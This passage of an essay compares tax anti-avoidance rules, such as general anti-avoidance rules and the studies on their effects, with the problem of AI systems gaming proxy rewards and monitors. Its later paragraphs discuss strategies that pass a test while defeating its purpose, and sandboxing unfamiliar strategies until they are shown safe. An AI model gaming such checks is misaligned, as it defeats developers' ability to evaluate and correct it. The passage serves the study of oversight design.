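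But banks also paid for restructurings that got around the rule by passing the conduits' small expected loss to outsiders. GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* describes a plan to use hedge funds for this. Rulemakers had wanted to capture who really bore the risk, but they had to define that with a calculation, and banks structured their deals around it. An outcome-based monitor for an AI system has the same weakness if it measures only a proxy for what developers care about.

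A *general anti-avoidance rule* is less specific. It lets a tax authority deny the tax benefit of a transaction that has no substantial purpose except to save tax, even if the transaction follows the wording of every other rule. The authority does not have to foresee the scheme. With iBOB, the simulated tax shelter, the authority could in principle have objected that nobody ever meant to pay the promissory note.

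There is good evidence that such rules reduce avoidance. *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) compared companies in countries that introduced or strengthened a general rule with companies elsewhere, and found that avoidance fell significantly. The effect was strongest among companies that had avoided the most tax, and in countries where the taxpayer has the burden of proof. *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance in China* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) also found less avoidance among 517 Chinese companies after a general rule took effect in 2008.

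The main drawback is legal uncertainty, because companies may not know in advance which arrangements the authority will accept. A draft of the first study, Cowx and Kerr's *The general anti-avoidance rule* (2020), notes that it can be hard to tell a genuine transaction with a tax advantage from a device for avoiding tax. Courts may also reject a general rule. Poland introduced one in 2003, and its constitutional court struck it down the next year.

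The evidence on the size of this drawback is mixed. The same draft found that companies' tax rates became less volatile under a general rule, which suggests that their tax risk fell. But a company with a steadier rate may still have been unable to predict how the authority would treat a particular deal.

Investment is another possible measure. According to Cowx and Kerr's *Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment*, growth in foreign investment fell by 7.4 to 13.1 percentage points after countries adopted one of three kinds of anti-avoidance rule, including general ones. Uncertainty about enforcement may have deterred investors, but they may also simply have expected to pay more tax.

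Adding more rules may eventually do more harm than good. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Koch, Rehrl and Spengel (2026) reviewed the European Union's measures against tax avoidance. They accept that individual rules, including general ones, usually reduce avoidance, but conclude that together the rules have raised little extra revenue compared with the complexity, compliance costs and distortions they have created.

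An AI developer could adopt a general rule that denies reward to any strategy that passes a test while defeating its purpose. In the coin problem, replacing the answer checker with a model that graded the whole response was a small step toward this. But companies can drop a scheme before trying it if they foresee that an authority will reject it, whereas a search usually has to produce a strategy before anyone can penalize it. Denying reward also removes strategies, so an imperfect judge would cause the same drift.

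The result on the burden of proof may transfer better. Developers could keep every unfamiliar strategy in a sandbox until someone shows it is safe, so a violation that no monitor recognizes would stay there by default. Useful strategies would also have to wait. In the illustration with 70 uncovered strategies and 10 reviews per batch, the queue would grow by 60 each time.
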